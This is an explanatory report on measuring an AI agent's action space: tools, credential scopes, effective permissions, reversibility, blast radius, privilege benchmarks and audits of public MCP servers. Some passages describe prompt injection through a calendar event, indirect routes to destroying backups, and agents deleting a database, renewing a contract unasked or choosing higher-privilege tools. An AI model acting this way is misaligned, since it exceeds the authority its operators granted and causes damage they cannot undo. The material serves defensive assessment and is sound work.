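# Measuring the breadth, reversibility and blast radius of an AI agent's action space

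## What an agent's action space is and what can be measured about it

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling software functions, using each result to choose the next call until it finishes the task or gives up. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix code and process invoices. A chatbot can draft a letter granting a refund for a person to review and send, while an agent with the right connections can send the letter and pay out the money itself. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take through its connections. Two agents that run on the same model can have very different action spaces. Anyone who chooses, approves or regulates an agent therefore has reason to ask how much its action space covers, how far people could undo its actions, and how much damage a single error or attack could cause.

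### Tools, credentials and permissions

An agent's tools are the functions it can call. A tool may read something (search a mailbox), compute something (add up a column) or change something outside the model (send a message, delete a file). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as tool invocations, including low-risk lookups, because a lookup also needs permission. Most tools do one narrow job, but a general-purpose tool, such as a web browser or a command shell, gives the agent an unconstrained environment. In a shell, the agent can run any command the operating system accepts. One such tool can replace thousands of narrow ones, so counting an agent's tools can understate what it can do.

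Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Before then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom integration. Under MCP, a small program called a server offers one or more tools in a common format, and any compatible agent can call them. Users routinely connect several servers to one session, so the agent may have a set of tools that no publisher designed or reviewed as a set.

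A tool that reaches a mailbox or a database usually needs a credential, such as a password, a key or a temporary token, which the service checks before it responds. Credentials often carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail" or "send mail". Scopes determine which actions the service will accept from the agent, but not whether those actions belong to the task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. If the vendor and the amount fall within the payment rules, the payment system would allow the renewal, even though nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

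Least privilege is the security principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies it to an agent that investigates a failed software release. The agent can read the logs, configuration and health checks, but it cannot start or reverse a release. If it proposes returning to the earlier version, a person or a separate policy check authorises that one operation with a token that expires after the call. However, Jarmak also cites one organisation's account of a year of internal agents, in which very narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes grow into large ones.

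Narrow permissions matter more for agents than for ordinary programs because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. A language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from ones a stranger has planted in a web page or an email. In a post on how servers describe their tools, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project recounts a demonstration in which the planted text was in the description of a Google Calendar event, and the agent had both a calendar tool and a tool for running code on the user's machine. Someone who writes a calendar invitation has no access to the recipient's computer, but the agent does, so Surapani and colleagues treat the attack as a way of borrowing another person's authority. An attacker who succeeds can attempt any action available to the agent, including ones its ordinary work never requires.

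That reach often exceeds what the agent's configuration declares. An agent's effective permissions are everything it can bring about, including through inherited credentials and other systems that act on its requests. Jarmak retells a practitioner's report, from spring 2026, of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, because the same credentials gave access to both the live database and the backup store. This single self-reported account doesn't show how often such failures happen, but anyone can check their own system for the same fault by attempting a forbidden write on a copy, under the agent's identity, and confirming that the system refuses it. A prompt instruction to leave the backups alone would not have changed what the agent's credentials could reach. Even if the system refuses to let an agent delete a backup, the agent may still be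 able to edit the access policy that protects it.

### Action space, autonomy and goal complexity

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 public MCP tools, distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy and goal complexity, which people often conflate with it. Autonomy is how far the agent carries out tasks without outside direction, and it depends on how the system is configured. Voice assistants such as Siri ask for input at most steps, while a user can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to complete many steps from one prompt. Goal complexity is the ability to pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into parts and planning over a long period. It depends on the underlying model, how much text the model can take in at once, and how well the system's memory carries over between stretches of work. Neither property depends on the agent's tools, which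 define its action space. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code tool with the right tokens. Three different tool lists can therefore give access to the same files.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) draws nearly the same line between action space and autonomy, and makes the action space depend on the permissions attached to each tool as well as on the tools. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) shows how the two vary separately for a software engineering agent:

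| | Smaller action space | Larger action space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists the files in a directory, needs approval to read any one of them, cannot write or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, cannot write or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result without asking |

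Human approval is hard to place in this scheme because it lowers autonomy and also limits what the agent can accomplish, as when a person can refuse a payment. OpenAI addresses this with the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. An approval step reduces what the agent can finish alone without changing its tools or credentials, but only if a refusal blocks the action. IMDA recommends that organisations enforce approvals in the surrounding system where they can, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its instructions.

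Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade an agent's *efficacy*, its ability to perceive and causally affect its environment, rather than its action space. One scale runs from observation only, through limited and intermediate impact, to comprehensive impact. A second scale sorts environments into simulated, mediated (where a human has to carry out what the agent proposes) and physical. The two scales together determine a level from E.0 to E.5, so an agent with limited impact in a physical environment and an agent with intermediate impact in a mediated one are both rated E.3.

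Unlike a tool list, the grid reflects that the same power matters more in some places than in others, but it fits present-day software agents poorly. An agent that wires money or erases a customer database with no person in between works in an environment that is neither simulated, nor mediated, nor made of tangible objects. The grid also gives every observation-only agent a score of zero, although an agent that can read medical records can also repeat them to the wrong person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a mathematical alternative, empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. Empowerment is a poor guide to harm, because an email that leaks confidential data to a stranger who never replies hardly changes what the agent perceives next. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their grid as a rough first guide and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility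 could improve it. Stein also leaves the reversibility of actions to future work.

### Breadth, reversibility and blast radius

Three quantities describe an action space well enough to compare agents. Breadth is how many kinds of action, resources and systems it covers. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and with how much effort and expense people can undo an action's effects. Blast radius is the set of resources that one mistake or compromise can reach, and the effects it can have, before something stops it. Breadth and blast radius are properties of the whole agent, while reversibility is primarily a property of each action, and one agent's actions may range from easily reversible to irreversible.

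An agent's breadth, reversibility and blast radius can vary independently, as three invented examples show. A software company gives an agent forty tools inside a sealed test environment that the company wipes every night. The agent's breadth is large, but the wipe reverses everything it does, and its actions affect nothing outside the environment. A courier firm's agent has one tool, which texts one customer a day with a delivery time. Nobody can unsend a text, so the action is irreversible, but the worst result is one misinformed customer. An online shop's agent can only switch the checkout page on or off. One wrong call stops every sale in every country until another call restores the page. This agent's breadth is small and its blast radius is the whole business. The switch is reversible, although the sales lost in the meantime may not come back.

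Restoring a setting does not undo what people did while it was wrong, and IMDA notes that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers later obligations, as a sale or signed contract does. Read access is harder to classify. It changes no records, but OpenAI's guide and Jarmak both argue that an agent may disclose anything it can read, and nobody can make a recipient unlearn a secret. Whether read access counts as reversible therefore depends on where the information can go next.

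The quantities also affect one another. A deleted database is recoverable as long as a backup exists, but in the incident Jarmak describes, the backup was within the agent's blast radius, so the deletion was permanent. An assessor who had graded the deletion as reversible because backups existed would have been wrong.

### Possible damage and the probability of misbehaviour

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. IMDA makes the same division, placing the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions under impact, and its autonomy and the complexity of its task under likelihood. Measuring an action space covers only impact, meaning the damage an agent could do with its access, and not how often the agent would do it.

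One reason to keep the two apart is that they have different causes. In Stein's account, the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency ends in a harmful action. Replacing the model may change the probability of an error while leaving every permission the same. Adding a payment tool changes what the agent can do but not its tendency to misbehave. The two also require different evidence. An assessor can read scopes from a configuration and test them by attempting a forbidden call, and the result holds until somebody changes a role or a tool. Estimating a probability of misbehaviour takes many trials, and the estimate may not carry over to a new task or a more inventive attacker. Jarmak cites a benchmark in which agents gave unsafe signals in 68 percent of 6,560 runs on tasks with planted risks, and warns that this figure does not estimate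 how often agents cause incidents in ordinary use.

Impact and likelihood do not separate cleanly, and IMDA lists access to external systems under both. An agent that can send data to outside services can leak more, which raises the impact, and an agent that reads outside content meets more prompt injections, which raises the likelihood. A web-browsing tool lets an agent do both. Measuring possible damage alone is useful for deciding how much an agent should be able to reach. A bank similarly limits how much cash a cashier can reach without first estimating how honest the cashier is, though it does not judge the cashier by that amount. But possible damage alone can make every capable agent look alarming, so people also need the probability to decide whether an agent is worth deploying.

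Developers, security reviewers and regulators need these measurements at different times. A developer choosing tools needs to know what one more would add to those already present, since a harmless mailbox search can become dangerous when the agent also has a tool that sends data out. A security reviewer usually arrives when the tools are already in place. Under OpenAI's guide, reviewers ask which credentials and systems become reachable, which outcomes are irreversible, costly or hard to detect, and what independent boundary would hold if the agent were mistaken or manipulated. Regulators rarely see any single agent's configuration, so they need a measure they can track across a whole market. Stein built the monitor of public MCP tools partly for that purpose, in a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England that examined, among other things, agents' growing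 access to payment tools.

### Three invented agents

The worked examples from here on use three invented agents, whose details are simple enough for a reader to check every calculation by hand.

The support agent answers customers of an online shop. It has six tools:

| Tool | What it does | Limit or way back |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Reads a customer's message | Changes nothing |
| get_customer | Reads a customer's record | Changes nothing |
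| update_customer | Edits a customer's record | The system keeps old versions for 30 days |
| issue_refund | Pays money to a customer | Up to $200 for each refund |
| send_email | Sends a message | Any address |
| delete_customer | Removes a customer's record | Permanent |

The reporting agent answers managers' questions about sales, stock and staffing. Each of its twenty tools reads from an internal database, and none can write. The agent cannot send email, call a website or pass data to another system, and its answers go only to the manager who asked.

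The coding agent fixes bugs using a single tool, a command shell with network access. Through that shell it can do whatever the account it runs under can do, including editing or deleting files, installing software and sending data to any address the network allows. If a developer has left a database password or a cloud key on the same machine, the agent can use those too. A ranking by number of tools would still put it last of the three agents and the reporting agent first, because the shell counts as one tool.

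## Listing and counting what the agent can do

An assessor first needs a list of the actions an agent can take. The agent's configuration is a natural place to start, but it includes only what someone chose to write down. A full inventory begins with the tool list, then covers the agent's credentials, the machine it runs on, and the other systems that respond to its actions.

### The inventory procedure

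The order below runs from what is easiest to see to what is easiest to miss.

1. List the declared tools. For each one, record the arguments it accepts and whether it reads, computes or changes something. A user may have connected several MCP servers to one session, so the list should come from a running session and not from one server's documentation.

2. List the credentials and look up what each scope authorises. A scope's name is a poor guide to its contents, but some providers publish the full mapping. Google lists the scopes that authorise each operation in 517 of its programming interfaces, and Microsoft publishes a similar file for Graph, the interface to its business services. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, uses these tables to work out what a set of scopes allows. If M(s) is the set of operations that scope s authorises, a set of scopes F allows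 A(F), the union of M(s) over every s in F. A union counts each operation once, which matters because scopes overlap. If a "read customers" scope allows listing and viewing, and a "write customers" scope allows listing, viewing, editing and deleting, the two together allow four operations, not six.

3. Record the range of every argument: which records, which recipients, what amounts. Scopes rarely settle this. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, point out that OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account, authorises money transfers in general when the user's task calls only for sending $100 to Bob. Any tighter limit has to come from the tool's code or the service behind it. The inventory should give the widest value the system accepts and name the component that refuses anything wider. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions goes down as no limit.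 The support agent's refund tool stops at $200 per refund, but nothing caps the number of refunds, so its entry reads "$200 each, no total".

4. Record what files and network addresses the agent's programs can reach. This step matters most for a general-purpose tool such as a shell, whose arguments set almost no limit. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under restrictions, grades an environment on network access, file access and account privilege, each of which can be open, restricted or locked. That gives 27 possible settings, and each setting binds every program on the machine, including any the agent writes for itself. An assessor who borrows this grid should also write down the exceptions. If a restricted network still allows one site that accepts uploads, data can leave through that site.

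5. Identify the accounts the agent inherits. Some agents act as the user who started them, and others have a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and not to a person. An agent that acts as its user has a larger action space when an administrator runs it than when a trainee does. The machine may hold further identities that nobody meant to hand over. In *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, the software company Permit.io lists command-line programs that are already logged in, open browser sessions, tokens stored for automated builds, and MCP servers that pass requests on to other services. Permit.io sells authorisation software and has an interest in the problem, but anyone can check the list by logging in under the agent's account and looking.

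6. Find the other services that will act on the agent's behalf. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may start sub-agents with credentials of their own. Ordinary automation has the same effect. For everything the agent can write to, the assessor should find out which systems read it and what they do next. Suppose the online shop's warehouse software ships a replacement whenever a message arrives in a certain inbox. The support agent can email any address, so it can ship goods, although it has no shipping tool.

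### Declared and effective permissions

In the warehouse example, the agent's effective permissions exceed its declared ones. Such a gap can also defeat a deliberate restriction. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its cloud storage but wants its snapshots (saved copies of a disk) to survive any mistake the agent makes, so it denies the agent the operation that deletes a snapshot. When a tester tries to delete one under the agent's identity, the cloud service refuses, and the restriction appears to work.

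The agent can still edit the retention rule, which determines how long the backup service keeps each snapshot. If it changes thirty days to one, the backup service deletes almost every snapshot that night, using its own credentials. No permission check fails, because the agent is allowed to edit the rule and the backup service is allowed to delete snapshots. Other permissions may have the same effect. An agent that manages encryption keys could make an encrypted snapshot unreadable by destroying its key. An agent that can start jobs under an administrator's role could start one that deletes the snapshot.

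Security engineers call the backup service in this case a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do something for a requester who lacks it. An assessor can find such indirect routes by working backwards from a result. For example, deleting a snapshot is only one of several operations that can make it impossible to restore. The assessor lists those operations, whoever performs them, and checks whether the agent can cause each one.

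*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) treats effective permissions as a set of operation and resource pairs, and explains why that set can't simply be read from a configuration. A system that issues credentials can account only for the permissions it has issued, not for credentials stored inside tools, tokens that a server has kept, or confused deputies. An inventory of effective permissions is therefore a lower bound, because it contains only the routes that somebody has found.

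Declared permissions can also overstate what an agent can do. A tool may stay on the list after its credential has expired, or a scope may cover a mailbox that the company has closed. Trying each action on a copy of the system shows where the declared permissions overstate or understate what the agent can do.

### Counting the three agents

The inventory gives four simple measures: the number of tools, the number of scopes, the number of resources the agent can reach, and the share of its permissions that a task leaves unused. In the three invented examples, the shop has 10,000 customers, and the support agent's credential carries five scopes: read tickets, read customers, write customers, create refunds and send mail. The reporting agent has three scopes, for reading sales, stock and staffing data. The coding agent's shell has no scopes, because the operating system decides what its account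 may do.

| | Support agent | Reporting agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 6 | 20 | 1 |
| Scopes | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Reachable resources | 10,000 customer records, the ticket queue, the refund account, any email address | Sales, stock and staffing data | Every file and address open to its account |
| Tools a typical task leaves unused | 3 of 6 (50%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The typical tasks in the last row are a customer asking where a parcel is, a manager asking for last month's sales, and a developer asking for a bug fix. Answering the customer requires three of the support agent's tools: read_ticket, get_customer and send_email.

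The share of unused tools ranks the agents in the same order as the number of tools, with the reporting agent first and the coding agent last. Ranking them by possible damage reverses that order. The coding agent can destroy or leak anything its account can reach, the support agent can permanently delete customer records and pay out refunds nobody is owed, and the worst the reporting agent can do is give a manager a wrong or indiscreet answer. Ranking them by number of scopes puts the support agent first and the coding agent last again.

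In a sealed container with no credentials and no network, the coding agent would be less dangerous than the support agent. Its tool count would be one with or without the container, so the count does not indicate how dangerous it is.

The resources an agent can reach are a better indication of the damage it could do, but they are hard to count. The reporting agent can reach three data sets or several million rows, depending on the unit, and there is no useful count for "any email address".

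### Why counts mislead

The coding agent's shell is an extreme case of one broad tool doing the work of many narrow ones, but ordinary tools distort the count too. The shop could replace the reporting agent's twenty tools with one that runs read-only queries on the same data. The count would fall, but the agent could still read everything it could before. Splitting one tool into ten raises the count without letting the agent do anything new.

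Counting scopes has a similar problem because providers divide their services differently. In Microsoft Graph, according to Xu, a permission called Directory.ReadWrite.All gives access to 355 endpoints (an endpoint is an address to which programs send a particular kind of request), while DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All gives access to 11. Each counts as one scope, and Microsoft rates both at level 4 on its own scale of 1 to 4. Xu also compared 8,952 pairs of scopes within Google's services and found that in 5,879 pairs, about two thirds, both scopes authorise exactly the same operations. Adding the second scope of such a pair raises an agent's scope count without letting it do anything more. Comparing the scope count of an agent that uses Google's services with that of one that uses Microsoft's is therefore close to meaningless.

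What an agent can do depends mostly on the arguments its tools accept, and none of the counts includes them. The support agent's delete_customer tool takes the identity of one customer. A version that took a search filter instead could delete all 10,000 records in one call if the agent left the filter empty, but it would still count as one tool with one scope. Likewise, if the shop changed send_email so that it could send only to the customer who opened the ticket, the agent could no longer trigger the warehouse or send customer data to a stranger, but it would still have six tools and five scopes. Weighting each tool by the damage it allows can partly correct for this, but only if the weights account for arguments.

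### What counts are good for

Counts are more reliable when the units stay the same, as they do between two versions of one agent. If the support agent's next version has seven tools because a developer added one that exports customer records, the assessor can see from the changed count that there is a new tool to examine. Repeating the count on live sessions also catches unplanned growth, such as when a user connects another MCP server or a publisher adds tools to an existing one. The comparison should cover argument ranges as well, since raising the refund limit from $200 to $2,000 does not change any count. The assessor should also investigate a fall in the number of tools, because a developer may have replaced six narrow tools with one broad tool.

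The share of unused permissions helps an owner find grants to remove. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. A broad, older type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository open to its user. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, which leaves 95 percent of the tools unused. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works on all of them, the token allows 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. The task needs two of these, so 99.9 percent are unused. Both figures are correct, so a report of unused permissions has to state what it counts, such as tools or combinations of tool and repository.

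Excess permissions on this scale predate agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used 1 percent of their permissions, and a 2022 study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. They suggest removing permissions that an agent has not used during a review period, if its owner approves. The period has to be long enough to include rare but legitimate work, such as a year-end report. For a general-purpose tool, the assessor should count the resources the agent reaches through it. The coding agent uses its shell on every task, so it appears to have no unused permissions, but a log of the files it opened and the addresses it contacted would show how much of its access it did not use.

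### Benchmarks of excess privilege

Several benchmarks test whether agents leave surplus permissions alone. They are more relevant to the probability of misbehaviour than to the possible damage, but they show why surplus tools are worth counting.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher privilege. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six tools could complete the task in every scenario. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager. The lower-privilege tools go through the normal personnel system, while one of the higher-privilege tools writes directly to the database and skips the usual checks. The lower-privilege tools sometimes fail with a temporary error, such as a lost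 connection, and the agent has five turns. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models exceeded 30 percent on this measure. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. GPT-5.2 chose higher-privilege tools mostly after errors. It did so immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues also tested whether safety training carries over to choosing tools. Training two models to refuse harmful requests cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its use of higher-privilege tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Refusing a harmful request and choosing the narrower of two permitted tools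 appear to be separate skills.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and found that the main measure of over-privileged selection misses many cases. In their setup, each lower-privilege tool fails on the first call and works on the second. The measure does not count an agent as over-privileged if it tries all three lower-privilege tools once and then turns to a higher-privilege tool, although a retry would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0 percent on this measure but used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 87.3 percent of scenarios. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 5.7 and 16.0 percent.

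A low rate can also mean that the agent did not finish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks, because it usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, stopped and reported the failure. Stopping is safe, but it does not show that the agent can do the work with narrow tools. The rerun also gave Llama-3.1-8B a rate of 12.9 percent, against 55.9 percent in the original. The two studies differed in details such as the order of the tools and how the model was run, so small gaps between models on this benchmark deserve little weight.

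*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests skills as well as tools. A skill is a document that tells an agent how to carry out one kind of task and what it may do along the way. FORTIS covers email, online shopping and file management, with 60 skills and 174 tools, each assigned one of five privilege levels from observation to bulk or administrative control. The models do not see the levels. In the first test, a model has to pick the least privileged skill that is sufficient for each of 600 requests. In the second, it receives a skill with each of 1,543 requests and has to pick tools that stay within that skill.

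Ten models failed at choosing skills in 35.5 to 52.7 percent of cases and at choosing tools in 45.2 to 66.6 percent. The wording of the request mattered more than the choice of model. When a request made the necessary authority nearly explicit, models chose the wrong skill in 3.3 to 16.7 percent of cases. When the wording implied a broader scope than the task required, they did so in 75.3 to 87.3 percent. Li and colleagues also designed the broader tools to need fewer arguments, so that a tool covering a whole mailbox, for example, did not require a folder name. Models chose badly in at least 75 percent of the requests where this made the broader tool more convenient.

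The headline rates for tools probably overstate excess privilege. FORTIS counts a selection as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the reference set, even a harmless one. The failure rate also includes empty or unreadable answers, which account for 22.8 of GPT-5.4's 66.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues write that failures always go toward more privilege, but their failure rate leaves out selections that were too narrow. Subtracting each model's exact-match and failure rates from 100 percent gives the share of these narrow selections, which is between 17 and 29 percent for every model.

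Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, test whether models can write an agent's permissions. Their benchmark, AuthBench, gives a model an instruction and a terminal environment, and the model states which files the agent may read, write or execute. People have reviewed the permission labels for its 120 tasks, and programs check whether the work succeeds and what an attack achieves. A model can fail by leaving out a file that the task needs or by granting access to one that it does not. This is closer to an assessor's job than choosing between six tools, because the model has to decide what to allow before any work begins.

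All three benchmarks depend on knowing the smallest sufficient set of permissions. ToolPrivBench's reviewers discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous, and Li and colleagues built FORTIS so that each request has a single least-privileged skill. Xu tested whether real permission systems also have a single minimal set for each task, using tasks generated from the providers' own tables. On Microsoft Graph, between 29.8 and 33.3 percent of tasks had two or more minimal sets, none of which contained another. On Google, 3.2 percent of comparable tasks did. These rates are based on the published tables and do not measure how often a working agent would meet the problem.

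In one of Xu's examples, an agent has to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. A BigQuery credential is enough, and it allows 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change data. A read-only credential for Google's whole cloud platform is also enough, and it allows 565 operations across 27 services. The BigQuery credential allows fewer operations, but the read-only one avoids the risk of unwanted changes. Xu found that six frontier models, offered a mixture of minimal and larger sets, chose a minimal one in 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1 percent, however, another option was at least as small on all four of Xu's measures (operations, writes, services reached and administrative power). Xu proposes that benchmarks report which minimal set an agent chose, and that whoever approves a grant should see the alternatives. For the BigQuery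 task, that person would have to decide whether the wider view of the company's data or the power to change some of it is the greater concern.

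## Auditing the permissions that public tool servers expose

An inventory of a single agent shows what that agent can do, but not whether its access is unusual. MCP makes comparison possible because thousands of servers are public, on open code sites and in registries (searchable lists of servers), and they all offer their tools in the same format. Researchers have audited these servers in bulk since 2025. An assessor can compare a server with their figures, provided the assessor knows which servers the researchers counted and how they examined them.

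### How an audit works

An audit starts by collecting servers. Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from the registry Smithery and two published lists. Stein removed duplicates, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers whose documentation clearly defined their tools. This left 19,388 servers from 73,338 candidates, with 177,436 tools in total.

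An audit of popular or well-documented servers describes the better-maintained part of the market. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a registry census of 24,135 and tried to connect to each without fixing anything. Of these, 37.5 percent never started and 48.8 percent completed the opening exchange of messages, compared with 66.7 percent of a hand-picked set that completed it.

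The next step is to extract each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. Stein had the model copy them from the README, the introductory page of a software project. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) connected a small client program to each of 100 servers and asked for its tool list, which gave 1,856 tools. Other researchers search the server's source code for the places where it registers a tool.

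A model or a set of rules then sorts the tools into classes. Stein gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tool's definition, a summary of its server and a fixed list of classes. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) instead groups the calls in each server's code by whether they access files, memory, the network or the operating system. Rules give the same answer every time but find only the patterns someone wrote down. A model handles unfamiliar wording better, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

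People therefore need to check a sample. Stein recruited 14 validators with master's or doctoral degrees, who each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. The usual measures of agreement are the percentage of matching labels and kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa equals (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the share of labels that match and C is the share expected to match by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

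Some audits also weight tools by use, since otherwise a tool nobody has installed counts as much as one on thousands of machines. Stein measured use by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the standard package registries for JavaScript and Python.

### What public tools let agents do

Stein classifies tools by direct impact and by generality. The direct-impact categories are perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse or plan; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. A tool is narrow-purpose if it works in a constrained environment, such as one company's API, and general-purpose otherwise.

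Of the three invented agents, the reporting agent has twenty narrow perception tools, the support agent has two narrow perception tools and four narrow action tools, and the coding agent has one general-purpose action tool. Stein treats general-purpose action tools as expanding an action space the most and narrow action tools as expanding it somewhat. That ranks the coding agent first, the support agent second and the reporting agent last. Unlike the tool count, this ranking matches the damage each agent could do. The classes are still coarse, since update_customer and delete_customer are both narrow action tools.

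Among public tools, the most numerous classes are not the most downloaded:

| Class | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| Narrow-purpose | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| General-purpose | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Action tools rose from 27 percent of monthly downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, they rose from 21 to 71 percent. Stein attributes the change mainly to general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. The general-purpose share of downloads grew from 41 to 50 percent while the share of published servers stayed near 21 percent, so the growth came from what developers chose to install rather than what publishers wrote.

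These are shares of downloads, which show that someone installed a server, perhaps once to try it, but not how often it was called. They also leave out copies that companies keep internally and servers that run remotely. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data. Software and other IT tools made up 90 percent of those downloads but about 80 percent of recorded uses on Smithery, so downloads probably overstate developers' share of use.

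Converting servers to tools adds a distortion, because Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a thousand people install a server with fifteen action tools and five perception tools, and another thousand install a server with one perception tool. Stein's method gives 15,000 action uses out of 21,000, or 71 percent. If each installation counted as one use, split evenly among the server's tools, the action share would be 38 percent. Nobody knows how often agents call each tool, so neither figure can be treated as the true share. The action share could also rise over time if popular servers merely added action tools that few agents call.

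Thirteen servers account for 79.3 percent of npm downloads, so one wrong label on a popular server could shift the download-weighted shares. The labels for perception, reasoning and action are fairly sound, with 81 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.7, but those for generality are weak, with 72 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.3. Since the model labelled only about a fifth of servers general-purpose, a validator who answered "narrow" every time would have matched it on roughly 79 percent of a random sample. One of the examples in Stein's prompt also labels a server with almost no documentation as general-purpose, although the final data exclude servers whose tools are unclear. The 45.4 percent figure is therefore much less certain than the 64.8 percent figure.

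Stein also estimated the stakes of action tools by matching each to an occupation and using a US government survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, though finance has more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern. Occupation is a rough guide to a tool's stakes, because tools for high-stakes jobs often do the low-stakes parts of those jobs. For example, the medical tools Stein found could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

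Stein also tracked payment tools over time. The model graded each server's payment powers as none (0), viewing payment information (1), creating a payment request (2), paying through a third party such as PayPal (3), or paying directly, as with cryptocurrency (4). The number of servers with payment tools grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Over the same period, public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold, from about 4,888 to 177,000. Payment tools seem to have grown about as fast as the market, though a regulator may still care more about their absolute number.

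Stein calls the results a lower bound on the actions available to agents, because companies also build private tools. AI coding agents may increase the undercount. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. If agents start writing tools as they need them, those tools may never reach a public registry. Stein suggests tracking published skills, since they can show uses that the tools behind them do not, such as filing tax returns with a browser tool.

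### Descriptions, source code and live servers

Stein's audit relies on publishers' descriptions of their tools. Researchers can also analyse the program itself or connect to running servers, and each approach misses different things.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | The declared purpose of many tools, at low cost | Anything the publisher left out or got wrong |
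| Source code | Which files, addresses and system functions the program could use | Tools the program creates while running, and the credentials and settings of a particular installation |
| Live servers | Which tools a server offers now, and whether it requires a credential | Servers on private machines, servers that refuse the test, and behaviour the test does not trigger |

Errors in tool descriptions are common. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compares the descriptions and code of 17,030 tools and finds at least one mismatch in 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35 percent. A relatively small group of servers accounts for many of the mismatches. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that 3,449 of 10,831 servers misstate the meaning of an argument. Publishers can attach safety labels to their tools, but Afsar found that 58.8 percent of tools in the random sample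 and 41.5 percent in the hand-picked set lacked them.

Source code can reveal actions that a description omits. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. For the four registries that link to code hosted elsewhere, they built a scanner that downloads each project, finds the functions it registers as tools, and traces the other functions and files those tools use. Standard rules then flag places where a tool's argument passes unchecked into a sensitive operation, such as a database query or a command.

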